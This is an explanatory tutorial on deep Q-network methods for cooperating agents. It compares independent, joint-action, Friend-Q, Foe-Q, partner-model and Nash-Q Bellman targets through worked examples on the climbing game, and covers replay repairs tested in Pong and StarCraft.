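# Deep Q-networks for cooperating agents: independent, joint-action and friend-or-foe learning

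## Cooperative games, Q-learning and the deep Q-network

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. It is a method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) learns by acting, receiving a numerical reward and adjusting its estimates. Researchers built the first DQNs for a single agent playing a video game. Many tasks need a team, though, and then the value of one agent's action depends on what its partners do at the same moment.

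The methods that extend DQN to teams handle this dependence differently. In independent DQN, each agent estimates the values of only its own actions and treats its partners as part of the environment. Joint-action DQN uses one network to estimate the value of every combination of the team's actions. In Friend-Q and Foe-Q, each agent learns its own values for those combinations. Friend-Q assumes that partners will play their part in the best combination, while Foe-Q assumes that they will act to minimise the agent's return. Value decomposition trains one team value computed from per-agent values. All of these methods use the training techniques of the single-agent DQN.

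### The cooperative Markov game

Suppose two warehouse robots, one at each end of a long shelf, must carry it to a loading dock. Each can move in four directions or stay put. If they move together, the shelf advances, and if they pull apart, they drop it. Both robots receive the same reward, such as 1 on delivery and a penalty for a drop.

The standard model of such a task is the cooperative Markov game, a multi-step decision problem in which several agents act at once and all receive the same reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls it a multi-agent Markov decision process and defines it by these parts:

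- a set of n agents;
- a set of states s, each a full description of the situation (here, the positions of the robots and the shelf);
- a set of actions for each agent, from which the team forms a joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ), the list of actions that all agents take in one time step;
- transition probabilities T(s, **a**, s′), the chance that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, **a**), which yields one number for the whole team;
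- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

The team tries to maximise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81. The game is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and joint action. With a single agent, it reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. The number of joint actions grows quickly with team size. If each robot has five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions and six have 15,625.

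When each agent observes only part of the state, the problem becomes what Amato and others call a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent generally has to choose actions based on its own history of observations and actions, because one observation may not be enough to determine the state. Finding the best set of policies (rules for choosing actions) takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas a fully observable problem can be solved in time polynomial in its size.

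### Q-learning with one agent

Q-learning maintains a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step the agent has a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, and it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

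Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap between Q(s, a) and the Bellman target that one update closes. The target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r alone. For a team, estimating the value of s′ also requires an assumption about what the partners will do next, and the multi-agent methods differ mainly in that assumption.

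Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example in which an agent stands in a column of three cells with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, all values start at 0, and the learning rate is 1, so each new target replaces the old estimate. In the first episode, the agent wanders until it steps down from cell 3, which sets the value of that move to 1. In the second, it steps down from cell 2 into cell 3. The reward is 0 and the next state has a value of 1, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, it steps down from cell 1 into cell 2, and the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

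| After episode | Down from cell 1 | Down from cell 2 | Down from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Moving up has lower values, 0.81 from cell 3 and 0.73 from cell 2, because it only delays the reward. An agent that picks the highest-valued move in each cell therefore walks straight down. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the last move would have risen from 0 to 0.5 on the first success and to 0.75 on the second. This is slower but works better when rewards are noisy.

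Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn the value of the best behaviour from data that some other behaviour produced, such as random exploration or an older version of the agent. With a single agent and a table of values, it converges to the true optimal values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers the learning rate suitably. The guarantee requires an environment with fixed rules, but a partner who is also learning violates this condition.

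### The four parts of a DQN

Q-learning with a table needs one entry for every pair of state and action, so it can't handle inputs such as camera images. DQN replaces the table with a neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the approach and reported state-of-the-art results on six of seven Atari games. The better-known 2015 version exceeded human-level performance on 29 of 49 games using the same architecture and settings for all of them, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

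**The network.** It takes in a state and outputs one value for each action, so a single pass is enough to find the maximum. The Atari network read the last four frames of the screen and had roughly 1.5 million weights. Training adjusts the weights θ to shrink the squared gap between the network's estimate and the Bellman target y:

loss = average of ( y − Q(s, a; θ) )², where y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

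The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of the target network. Under partial observability, practitioners often add recurrent layers, which carry a summary of past observations from step to step.

The agent stores each experience (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Random sampling breaks up the correlation between consecutive moments in a game, and storing experiences lets the agent use each one many times. Replay requires an off-policy method such as Q-learning because the stored data come from older versions of the agent. In a team, the data also come from older versions of the partners, which causes problems for independent DQN.

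The Bellman target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so each weight update would also change the target. DQN therefore computes targets with a frozen copy of the network, called the target network, which it updates only occasionally. Some implementations instead blend the new weights into the copy gradually, for example 0.1% at each step.

Training can diverge. Murphy describes a classic counterexample with seven states in which every reward is zero, so the correct value is zero everywhere, and the approximator can represent it exactly. Its weights still grow without limit when it learns from off-policy data with targets computed from its own estimates. DQN also combines function approximation, off-policy data and targets of this kind, and the target network is a heuristic remedy, so anyone training a variant should watch for Q-values that exceed the highest return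 possible in the task.

An agent using epsilon-greedy exploration takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) followed the usual Atari schedule, lowering ε from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first million steps and then holding it there. They tested the trained agents with ε at 0.01. The schedule matters more in a team than alone, because every agent's random moves alter the rewards its partners learn from.

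### Double DQN and overestimation

The maximum in the Bellman target also biases the target upwards. If several actions have the same true value, the maximum selects the highest estimate, so the target is too high on average even if the estimation errors average to zero. For errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that the maximum over m such actions is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. This is 0.67 for one robot with five actions and 0.92 for a network that maximises over the 25 joint actions of two robots, so joint-action methods should be more exposed to the problem.

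Overestimating all values equally would do no harm, since the ranking of actions would not change. In practice the errors differ between states, and each inflated value is used in the targets for the states before it.

Double DQN splits the maximum into two operations. The current network chooses the next action and the target network supplies its value:

y = r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

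Suppose two next actions are both worth 5. The current network estimates them at 5.5 and 4.8, and the target network at 4.9 and 5.3. Ordinary DQN uses the target network's maximum, 5.3. Double DQN selects the first action, because the current network rates it higher, and uses the target network's estimate of 4.9. An action now inflates the target only if the current network rates it highest and the target network also overestimates it. The two networks' errors are not fully independent, because the target network is an older copy of the current one.

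Van Hasselt and colleagues compared value estimates on a set of Atari games with the returns the trained agents earned. DQN's estimates ended well above the real returns, and Double DQN's were much closer. In two games with extreme overestimation, DQN's scores fell as the overestimation began. Double DQN needs no extra network, which makes it an easy default. It corrects the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum over estimated values, but not the errors caused by a partner's changing behaviour.

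### Training and acting together or apart

Two separate questions arise for the warehouse robots: what information the learner has during training, and what information each robot has when it acts.

Under centralised training and execution, one computer receives both robots' sensor data, picks a joint action and radios each robot its half. This gives the best information and the tightest coordination. In *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad (2019) point to three drawbacks: the number of joint actions typically grows exponentially with the team, the communication load becomes heavy, and the whole team depends on the central unit.

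Under decentralised training and execution, each robot learns from its own sensors, its own actions and the shared reward. Any single-agent method can be used this way. Decentralised training is the only option when the robots must learn on the warehouse floor with no central training phase.

Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between them, and Amato describes it as the most common arrangement. The robots train in a simulator where the learner has access to the full state and both robots' actions. Afterwards, each robot acts on its own observations, with no radio link.

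If both robots observe the full state, separate execution is nearly equivalent to central execution. Each robot can hold a copy of the same joint-action network, compute the team's best joint action and carry out its own half. This works only if both robots choose the same joint action. If passing a pillar on the left is as good as passing it on the right, two robots that learned separately, or that break ties differently, can choose different sides and drop the shelf.

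### Where the methods come from

Michael Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that game theorists, who called Markov games stochastic games, had convergence results for them in 1953, before the one-agent Markov decision process appeared in 1957. Littman brought the model into reinforcement learning, and his 1994 paper, *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learning-like algorithm for two agents with directly opposed goals.

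Tan (1993) began the comparison of independent with cooperating learners in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where hunters used Q-learning to catch randomly moving prey on a grid. Hunters that shared their experience or policies learned faster than independent hunters but ended at the same level. When it took two hunters to capture a prey, those that could sense their partner started slowly but reached a level that independent hunters could not. Reports from a short-sighted partner, however, made training worse. The hunters cooperated by sharing observations and experience, but each still learned values only for its own actions.

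In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) distinguished independent learners from joint-action learners, a distinction that most later work uses. Independent learners keep values only for their own actions. Joint-action learners keep values for every joint action and count how often the partner has taken each action, then use those counts to calculate the average value of each of their own actions. In joint-action DQN, by contrast, one controller chooses for every agent. In a one-step game that gave a reward of 10 when two agents matched and 0 when they did not, both kinds of learner came to coordinate, and over 100 trials the joint-action learners did only somewhat better. Claus and Boutilier attributed the small gap to the averaging, which leaves a joint-action learner with nearly the same values that an independent learner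 would have reached.

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, replaced the tally with a fixed assumption. Someone must label every other agent a friend or a foe in advance. The learner then assumes that its friends work together to maximise its value and its foes work together to minimise it (as summarised in *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

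All of this work stored Q-values in tables. In 2015 Tampuu and colleagues gave each of the two paddles in the video game *Pong* its own DQN, with the whole screen visible to both. In the cooperative version, both agents lost a point whenever either missed the ball. They learned to keep the ball in play for a long time and to delay serving it, since they could only lose points by playing. Sometimes both paddles settled at the top edge of the field and passed the ball horizontally. A random move at the edge can push a paddle in only one direction, so exploration does less harm there. The experiment showed that independent DQNs can learn to cooperate in one fully visible game. Because it varied the rewards but not the learning method, it did not show how they compare with learners that take a partner's actions into account.

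## Writing the Bellman target and naming its assumption about partners

The choice of method depends partly on what each agent observes when it acts, whether it sees the other agents' actions and rewards, and whether one designer controls all the learners.

Joint-action DQN uses a single controller that needs every agent's observations. In Friend-Q, Foe-Q and Nash-Q, each agent evaluates joint actions for itself, so each needs the full state or something close to it. Two warehouse robots that see different parts of the floor would compute different values and could disagree about which joint action is best. Independent DQN can work with whatever its agent observes. In Murphy's pseudocode, the input is the agent's own history of observations.

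To learn values for joint actions, an agent must also know what its partners did. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, use the term "perfect monitoring" for the condition in which each agent observes the others' actions and rewards. In a cooperative Markov game, an agent already knows its partners' rewards because everyone receives the same one, but it still has to observe their actions. A robot needs its partner's action only after the step, to store it with the experience, so a delayed log is enough for training. Without any record of its partner's actions, a robot can still train an independent DQN. Claus and Boutilier also describe an intermediate case, where each agent receives a noisy signal of the joint action.

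Whether an assumption about partners can be made true depends on who controls the learners. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, consider a designer who gives every agent its learning procedure. They conclude that equilibrium analysis has no role in this setting, because the agents are not free to deviate from the procedure. The designer can assume that partners will play their part and then build them to do so. If the second robot comes from another manufacturer, or the partner is a person, the same assumption is a guess about someone else's behaviour, even though the reward is shared.

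### One form for every target

Every method trains towards a target of the form

y = r + γ V(s′)

Shoham and colleagues use this form to compare the methods, which differ in two ways. A method may index its Q-values by the agent's own action or by the joint action, and it may compute V(s′), the value of the next state, using a maximum, an average, a minimum or an equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier studied one-step games, which have no next state. They saw that multi-step games would raise a difficulty, because the value of a future state can depend on whether the agents coordinate when they reach it.

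In the formulas below, Q without a subscript belongs to one network for the whole team, and Q₁ belongs to agent 1. The actions at the next state are a₁′ and a₂′. Target networks supply all the Q-values inside V. Each Bellman target also has a Double DQN version.

Suppose the team has received a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next state is the climbing game, a one-step game from Claus and Boutilier's paper with two agents and three actions each. The table gives the payoff both agents receive for each joint action, followed by the best, average and worst payoff for each of agent 1's actions. The best joint action, (a, a), is next to heavy penalties in the table.

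| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | 11 | −6.33 | −30 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 0 | 7 | −7.67 | −30 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3.67 | 0 |

The episode ends after this game, so the payoffs are also the correct Q-values of the joint actions at s′. We assume that every network over joint actions has learned them exactly, so any differences between the targets come only from the methods.

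The methods differ in which value they update from the same transition. If agent 1 played b and agent 2 played c to reach s′, independent DQN moves agent 1's value for b towards the target, while the other methods move the value for (b, c). At the last step of an episode, the target has no V term and equals the reward for every method. If the task were only the climbing game, all the targets would therefore be equal, and independent DQN would differ only in indexing values by each agent's own action instead of the joint action.

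### The maximum: joint-action DQN and Friend-Q

Joint-action DQN values the next state at its best joint action:

V(s′) = max over (a₁′, a₂′) of Q(s′, a₁′, a₂′)

The largest entry in the climbing game is 11, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9. Taking the maximum is justified here because the controller that computes it also chooses both agents' actions. Murphy notes that this kind of learning requires a single reward number for the whole team, which a cooperative game has by definition.

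Friend-Q uses the same formula with each agent's own network:

V₁(s′) = max over (a₁′, a₂′) of Q₁(s′, a₁′, a₂′)

The target is again 10.9, but it now depends on agent 1's assumption that agent 2 will play a, since agent 1 controls only its own action. Adams, Padmanabhan and Shekhar (2020) point out in *Resolving Implicit Coordination in Multi-Agent Deep RL with Deep Q-Networks* that the two methods share a formula, but that each Friend-Q agent keeps a separate network and chooses its action independently.

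The assumption can hold exactly when the agents use tables instead of networks. Bab and Brafman observe that if all agents see the full state, see each other's actions and start from identical Q-values, their Q-values stay identical throughout training. The agents then agree on which joint actions are best, although they can still choose different ones when several are tied. Separate neural networks usually start from different random weights and train on different samples, so their Q-values agree only approximately. Suppose agent 2's network estimates the value of (a, a) as 6.5 and every other value correctly. Agent 2 then prefers (b, b) and plays b, agent 1 plays a, and the team receives −30. Agent 1's target for the previous step is still 10.9, because the formula does not use agent 2's actual choice.

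Both methods need one output for every joint action. Adams and colleagues used 16 outputs in tasks where two agents had four actions each, and 25 in a task where they had five. In Friend-Q, each agent's network needs that many outputs.

### The average: partner models and independent DQN

Instead of assuming that its partner will cooperate perfectly, an agent can estimate what the partner tends to do. Let P̂(a₂′ | s′) be the estimated probability that agent 2 plays a₂′ in state s′. The next state's value is then

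V₁(s′) = max over a₁′ of Σ P̂(a₂′ | s′) Q₁(s′, a₁′, a₂′)

where the sum runs over agent 2's actions. This is the rule of Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, carried over to a multi-step game. If agent 2 plays its three actions at random with equal probability, agent 1's actions are worth −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. The best is c, and the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.67 = 4.3.

With several partners, the formula needs a probability for each combination of their actions. Claus and Boutilier multiply the partners' separate probabilities, which assumes that the partners choose independently. Claus and Boutilier consider it less reasonable to assume that the choices are also uncorrelated, because agents who learn together can develop correlated behavior without knowing it.

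Independent DQN has the simplest formula, and it does not mention the partner:

V₁(s′) = max over a₁′ of Q₁(s′, a₁′)

With the same random partner, its target is also 4.3. The average is hidden inside the Q-values. Agent 1's replay buffer stores its own action, the reward and what it observed next, but not what agent 2 did. Many stored transitions therefore look the same to the network and carry different outcomes. When agent 1 plays a in the climbing game, a third of them show 11, a third −30 and a third 0. A network trained on squared error does best by predicting the mean, which is −6.33. In general, the value it learns is

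Q₁(s, a₁) ≈ Σ μ(a₂ | s, a₁) × [ reward + γ × value of the next state, for the joint action (a₁, a₂) ]

where μ(a₂ | s, a₁) is the share of stored transitions from s, among those where agent 1 played a₁, in which agent 2 played a₂. Nobody chooses these weights. They follow from whatever the partner did while the buffer was filling.

Murphy gives the corresponding formula for the environment in his account of self-play, where an agent trains against a copy of its own policy. If agent 1 treats agent 2 as part of the environment, the probability of reaching s′ from s after a₁ is the average of T(s, (a₁, a₂), s′) over agent 2's policy. As agent 2 learns, its policy changes, and so do these probabilities. Such a change in one agent's effective environment, caused by other agents' learning, is called non-stationarity.

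Replay makes the average lag behind the partner's current policy. Suppose half the buffer comes from a period when agent 2 played at random and half from a later period when it always played b, and that agent 1 tried its own actions equally often in both. Agent 1's values are then about −18.17 for a, −0.33 for b and 4.83 for c, so c looks best and the target is 5.35. Against the partner's current policy, the correct values are −30, 7 and 6, so b is best and the target should be 7.3.

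The weights can also differ between agent 1's actions. If agent 1 mostly stopped playing b while agent 2 was still playing at random, its estimate for b stays near −7.67. Once agent 2 always plays b, the true value of b rises to 7, but agent 1 collects few new samples to correct its estimate.

A partner model gives the same target as independent DQN when both learn from the same partner behaviour, but it stores the payoffs separately from the partner's habits. Once agent 1 knows the nine joint values, it needs only new probabilities when agent 2 switches to b, and the target rises to 7.3 as soon as P̂ reflects the switch. That may take a while, since Claus and Boutilier point out that beliefs built on long experience need a great deal of contrary evidence to change. In initial experiments, they found it useful to base beliefs on a recent window of the partner's actions. Their learners counted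 actions in a single repeated game. With many states, a deep version would need a second network, or an extra output layer, to predict the partner's action from the state.

Shoham and colleagues call independent Q-learning "unmotivated" because its Q-values ignore the other agents' actions and because the maximum over such values is no longer a sensible estimate of the next state's value. Their objection concerns how the formula is derived and does not rule out good results when partners change slowly or mismatch penalties are small. Tampuu and colleagues' two *Pong* agents learned to keep the ball in play with the independent Q-learning target.

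### The minimum: Foe-Q

Foe-Q values the next state as if the partner would choose whatever is worst for agent 1. Agent 1 may choose at random, with probabilities p that it selects to make its worst case as good as possible:

V₁(s′) = max over p of min over a₂′ of Σ p(a₁′) Q₁(s′, a₁′, a₂′)

Here the sum runs over agent 1's actions. The randomness matters because the partner moves at the same time and can't see which action was drawn. Littman illustrated this in 1994 with rock, paper, scissors, where an opponent can beat any fixed choice but can only break even on average against an equal mix. In his small grid version of soccer, a good defender could block any predictable attacker.

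Finding p is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For the climbing game, agent 1 looks for the largest number v such that

- 11pₐ − 30p_b ≥ v, in case agent 2 plays a;
- −30pₐ + 7p_b + 6p_c ≥ v, in case agent 2 plays b;
- 5p_c ≥ v, in case agent 2 plays c;
- the three probabilities are at least 0 and add up to 1.

The solution is to play a with probability 6/47 (about 13%), never play b, and play c otherwise. This guarantees an average of 66/47, or about 1.40, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.40 = 2.26. Without random choice, the best guarantee is 0, from always playing c, and the target would be 1. Occasionally playing a raises the guarantee because it makes agent 2's most damaging reply less damaging.

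In a cooperative game the assumption behind this target is false, because agent 2 loses whatever agent 1 loses. The target is still useful as a lower bound, since agent 1 can expect at least 1.40 from this state whatever its partner does, if the Q-values are right. Neither the average nor the maximum guarantees this.

The minimax target is computationally demanding. Littman already found it "somewhat problematic" to solve a linear programme in the innermost loop of a learning algorithm, and a DQN that trains on batches of 128 transitions would have to solve 128 of them for each update. When agents take turns, a maximum over one agent's actions and a minimum over the other's is enough, because choosing randomly then has no advantage.

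### The equilibrium: Nash-Q

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, designed Nash-Q for games in which the agents' rewards may differ. Agent 1 estimates Q-values over joint actions for itself and for its partner. At the next state it treats the two sets of values as the payoffs of a one-step game and looks for an equilibrium, a joint action from which no single agent gains by changing its own action alone. It values the state at its own payoff there:

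V₁(s′) = Q₁(s′, a₁\*, a₂\*), where (a₁\*, a₂\*) is an equilibrium of the game with payoffs Q₁ and Q₂

To learn Q₂, agent 1 needs agent 2's rewards as well as its actions.

The climbing game has two equilibria in which neither agent chooses at random, (a, a) and (b, b). An agent that switches alone from (a, a) receives 0 or −30 instead of 11, and one that switches alone from (b, b) receives at most 6 instead of 7. The joint action (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 would gain by moving to b. The target is 10.9 if the method selects (a, a) and 7.3 if it selects (b, b). In a third equilibrium, each agent plays a with probability 5/16 and c otherwise. This equilibrium is worth 3.44 and would give a target of 4.09.

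The target therefore depends on a rule for choosing among equilibria. Adams and colleagues tried two rules: each agent picks the equilibrium with the highest value for itself, or the one with the highest sum of both agents' values. If the agents' Q-values agree, both rules select (a, a) here. The best joint action in a cooperative game is always an equilibrium, since neither agent can improve on the maximum by changing its action, so Nash-Q with either rule has the same target as Friend-Q. The target of 7.3 would come from a solver that returns the first equilibrium it finds.

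Separately trained networks do not always agree, however, and small errors can leave no pure-strategy equilibrium. For example, two agents may have two actions each, with every joint action truly worth 5. If agent 1's network overrates the joint actions in which the two match and agent 2's overrates those in which they differ, then from any joint action one agent would rather switch. For such cases, Adams and colleagues added a fallback rule in which each agent either takes its part of the joint action it values most, as in Friend-Q, or treats its partner's actions as equally likely and takes the action with the best average value. They also considered agents that cannot read each other's networks. Such an agent estimates its partner's values by running its own network with the partner's identity number as input.

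Hu and Wellman proved that Nash-Q converges under restrictions on the one-step games that arise during learning. According to Shoham and colleagues, each of those games must have either a joint action that is best for every agent or a saddle point, an equilibrium at which one agent's deviation never hurts the other. The condition must hold for the estimated values throughout training, which is hard to check in advance. Two grid games in Hu and Wellman's experiments violated this condition. Learning still converged consistently in the game with one equilibrium Q-function but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Two games are weak evidence, but the results fit the worked example, where several equilibria are enough to make the target ambiguous.

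Shoham and colleagues argue that if agents need an outside authority to choose the equilibrium, it is unclear why they should learn to coordinate. For a cooperative team under one designer, the designer can make that choice with a fixed rule such as "take the highest value". Friend-Q applies this rule without estimating a partner's values or solving a game at each update.

### The six targets side by side

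In the table, n is the number of agents and k the number of actions each has. The figures in brackets are for two robots with five actions each. All the targets have the form r + γV(s′), and the worked values are agent 1's targets for the transition into the climbing game.

| Method | How it computes V(s′) | Worked target | Assumption about partners | Information required | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
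| Independent DQN | Maximum over own actions | 4.3 with a random partner | They will behave as they did, on average, in the stored data | Own observations, own actions, reward | k per agent (5) |
| Joint-action DQN | Maximum over joint actions | 10.9 | None, because one controller chooses for all | All observations and actions in one place, during training and when acting | kⁿ in one network (25) |
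| Friend-Q | Maximum over joint actions, in each agent's own network | 10.9 | They will play their part in the joint action the agent values most | Full state, others' actions during training | kⁿ per agent (25) |
| Partner model | Maximum over own actions of the average over predicted partner actions | 4.3 with a random partner | They will act as the model predicts | Full state, others' actions during training | kⁿ per agent, plus k for each partner modelled (25 + 5) |
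| Foe-Q | Best worst case over random choices of own action | 2.26 | They will act to minimise the agent's return | Full state, others' actions during training | kⁿ per agent (25) |
| Nash-Q | Own value at an equilibrium of all agents' Q-values | 10.9 or 7.3 | They will play the same equilibrium | Full state, others' actions and rewards during training, or access to their networks | kⁿ for each agent's values, held by every agent (25 + 25) |

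## Training a separate network for each agent

An agent trained with independent DQN learns values for its own actions that average over whatever its partners did. This averaging does little harm when partners behave predictably, but it does a lot when they are still learning or when mismatched actions carry a heavy penalty.

### The training loop

Amato gives pseudocode for a partially observable task, in which every agent runs the same loop on its own data. With a Double DQN target, the steps for agent i are:

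1. Create a Q-network with one output for each of the agent's own actions, a target network with the same weights, and an empty replay buffer.
2. At each time step, feed the network the history h, a summary of what the agent has observed and done so far. Choose an action by epsilon-greedy exploration with rate ε. All agents act at the same moment.
3. Store the observation, action, reward and next observation, labelled with the episode and time step.
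4. Draw a batch from the buffer and compute the target for each stored step: y = r + γ Qᵢ(h′, argmaxₐ′ Qᵢ(h′, a′; θ); θ⁻), or y = r if the episode ended there.
5. Adjust the weights θ to reduce (y − Qᵢ(h, a; θ))².
6. Copy θ into the target network every C episodes, and lower ε on a schedule.
7. At intervals, switch off exploration for all agents, let them play their highest-valued actions, and record the team's return.

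Step 7 is necessary because every agent's random moves affect the returns during training. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one does so in a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) call this the global exploration in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. At ε = 0.05, it is 9.75% for two agents and 26.5% for six. They cut ε to 0.0005 for a test with 270 agents, but the global exploration was still 12.6%.

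### Shared weights, memory and reward

Agents with the same sensors and actions can share one network. According to *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025), sharing effectively multiplies the training batch by the number of agents, which can make training shorter and more stable. The drawback is that agents with the same input then behave identically. Suppose two warehouse robots give a shared network the same map, with nothing to identify which robot is choosing. Both receive the same values and take the same action, even if one should wait while the other turns. The usual remedy is to add an agent identifier to the input, such as (1, 0) for one robot and (0, 1) for the other.

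Sharing one network among agents does not always help. Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues tried it in *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2017), on tasks in which agents must catch moving targets at the same instant, and found no improvement over separate networks. Sharing also requires pooling the agents' data during training, so robots that learn on their own hardware need separate networks.

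Amato warns that under partial observability, a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. Omidshafiei and colleagues used a recurrent layer of 64 memory cells and trained it on short sequences of consecutive steps. Because the usual way of sampling such sequences gives the last steps of each episode fewer updates, they let sequences start before the episode's first step or run past its last one, and masked the empty positions. This gave every step an equal chance of contributing, which they found especially important when the only reward came at the end of the episode.

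The designer also chooses whether each agent gets its own reward or a team reward. *Quantum Frog* (2026) describes a cooperative game in which two frogs each have their own network, buffer and reward, although both observe the full state. If one frog's move gets the other hit, the first frog's reward need not change, so its training data may give it no reason to avoid the move. A team reward gives it a reason, but also makes each agent's contribution harder to detect.

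Two versions of a pursuit task, in which four predators with coarse vision must surround a prey, allow a rough comparison of individual and shared rewards. In the earlier version, from *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat rewarded each predator only for its own position. Plain independent Q-learners had not found even a mediocre strategy after 10 million steps. In the 2012 version, all four predators received the reward whenever at least one was in position, and the same kind of learner began to capture the prey after about 5 million steps. The 2012 predators also explored about half as often, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

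### Two paddles in *Pong*

Tampuu and colleagues varied the reward in *Pong* for putting the ball past the other paddle, while the player that missed the ball always lost 1 point. A reward of +1 made the game fully competitive, and −1 made it the cooperative version described earlier. Each pair trained for 50 epochs of 250,000 time steps and then played ten games. The table gives some of the results, with standard deviations for the paddle hits.

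| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Long rallies appeared only when the two rewards were equal or nearly equal. The spread is about as large as the mean because the paddles kept the ball going almost indefinitely in some games but not others. Random exploration alone restarts the game after a little over 400 frames, so agents that could not gain a positive reward had in effect stopped serving.

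The networks also overestimated their returns. In the competitive game, two equally skilled players should each expect a return of about 0, but both networks predicted about 0.5 in most situations. Tampuu and colleagues suggested Double Q-learning as a remedy.

The spread comes from ten games played by one trained pair at each setting, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. *Pong* is also an easy coordination problem, because the paddles take turns at the ball and returning it is a good move whatever the partner is doing. The shelf-carrying robots, by contrast, have to match their moves in the same time step.

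### Replay data from partners who have changed

Replayed data from partners' old policies can make an agent prefer the wrong action, as the climbing-game example showed. According to Amato, early independent recurrent DQNs did not use replay because it made performance worse.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two repairs. One is to weight each stored sample by how likely the partners would be to act that way now:

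w = (probability of the partners' stored actions under their current policies) / (probability of those actions when the agent stored the sample)

The loss for the sample becomes w(y − Q)². Suppose the buffer holds samples from when agent 2 chose each of its three actions with probability 1/3. Agent 2 now plays b but takes a random action with probability 0.05, so it plays b with probability 58/60 and a and c with probability 1/60 each. Samples in which it played b receive a weight of 0.967 / 0.333 = 2.9, and the others receive 0.05. The weighted average for agent 1's action a is (0.05 × 11 − 2.9 × 30 + 0.05 × 0) / 3 = −28.8, which is the correct value against agent 2's current policy. The unweighted average is −6.33.

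This method, a form of importance sampling, requires centralised training because the trainer must log the probabilities of the partners' actions and re-evaluate their current policies on old states. With several partners, the ratios are multiplied together, so the weights can become extreme. Foerster and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.01 and 2 and rescaled them for team size and average magnitude. As exploration fell late in training, most weights became very small, so few samples contributed much. The correction is exact only when agents observe the full state.

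The other fix adds a fingerprint to each observation, a few numbers that indicate when in training the sample was collected. Foerster and colleagues used the exploration rate and the training iteration. The network can then learn that a state was worth little when partners moved at random and more once they became competent. This method requires no information about partners' actions, but once policies have stopped changing, the network must learn to give many different fingerprints the same value.

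They tested both fixes in the video game *StarCraft*, with three or five soldiers fighting an equal number of computer-controlled ones. A separate agent controlled each soldier and saw only part of the map. Training lasted 2,500 episodes.

- Without replay, agents performed poorly in every setting. Ordinary replay did better each time, even with stale data.
- In networks without memory, fingerprints improved results greatly and importance weights only slightly.
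- In recurrent networks, neither repair helped with three soldiers. With five, fingerprints gave a clear improvement.
- Using both repairs together gave no further benefit.

Recurrent networks gained less from fingerprints because they can infer the stage of training from the agent's history. If an agent has just seen its allies move erratically, the episode is probably from early in training. Foerster and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model that predicted the exploration rate from the network's hidden state reasonably well, even without fingerprints.

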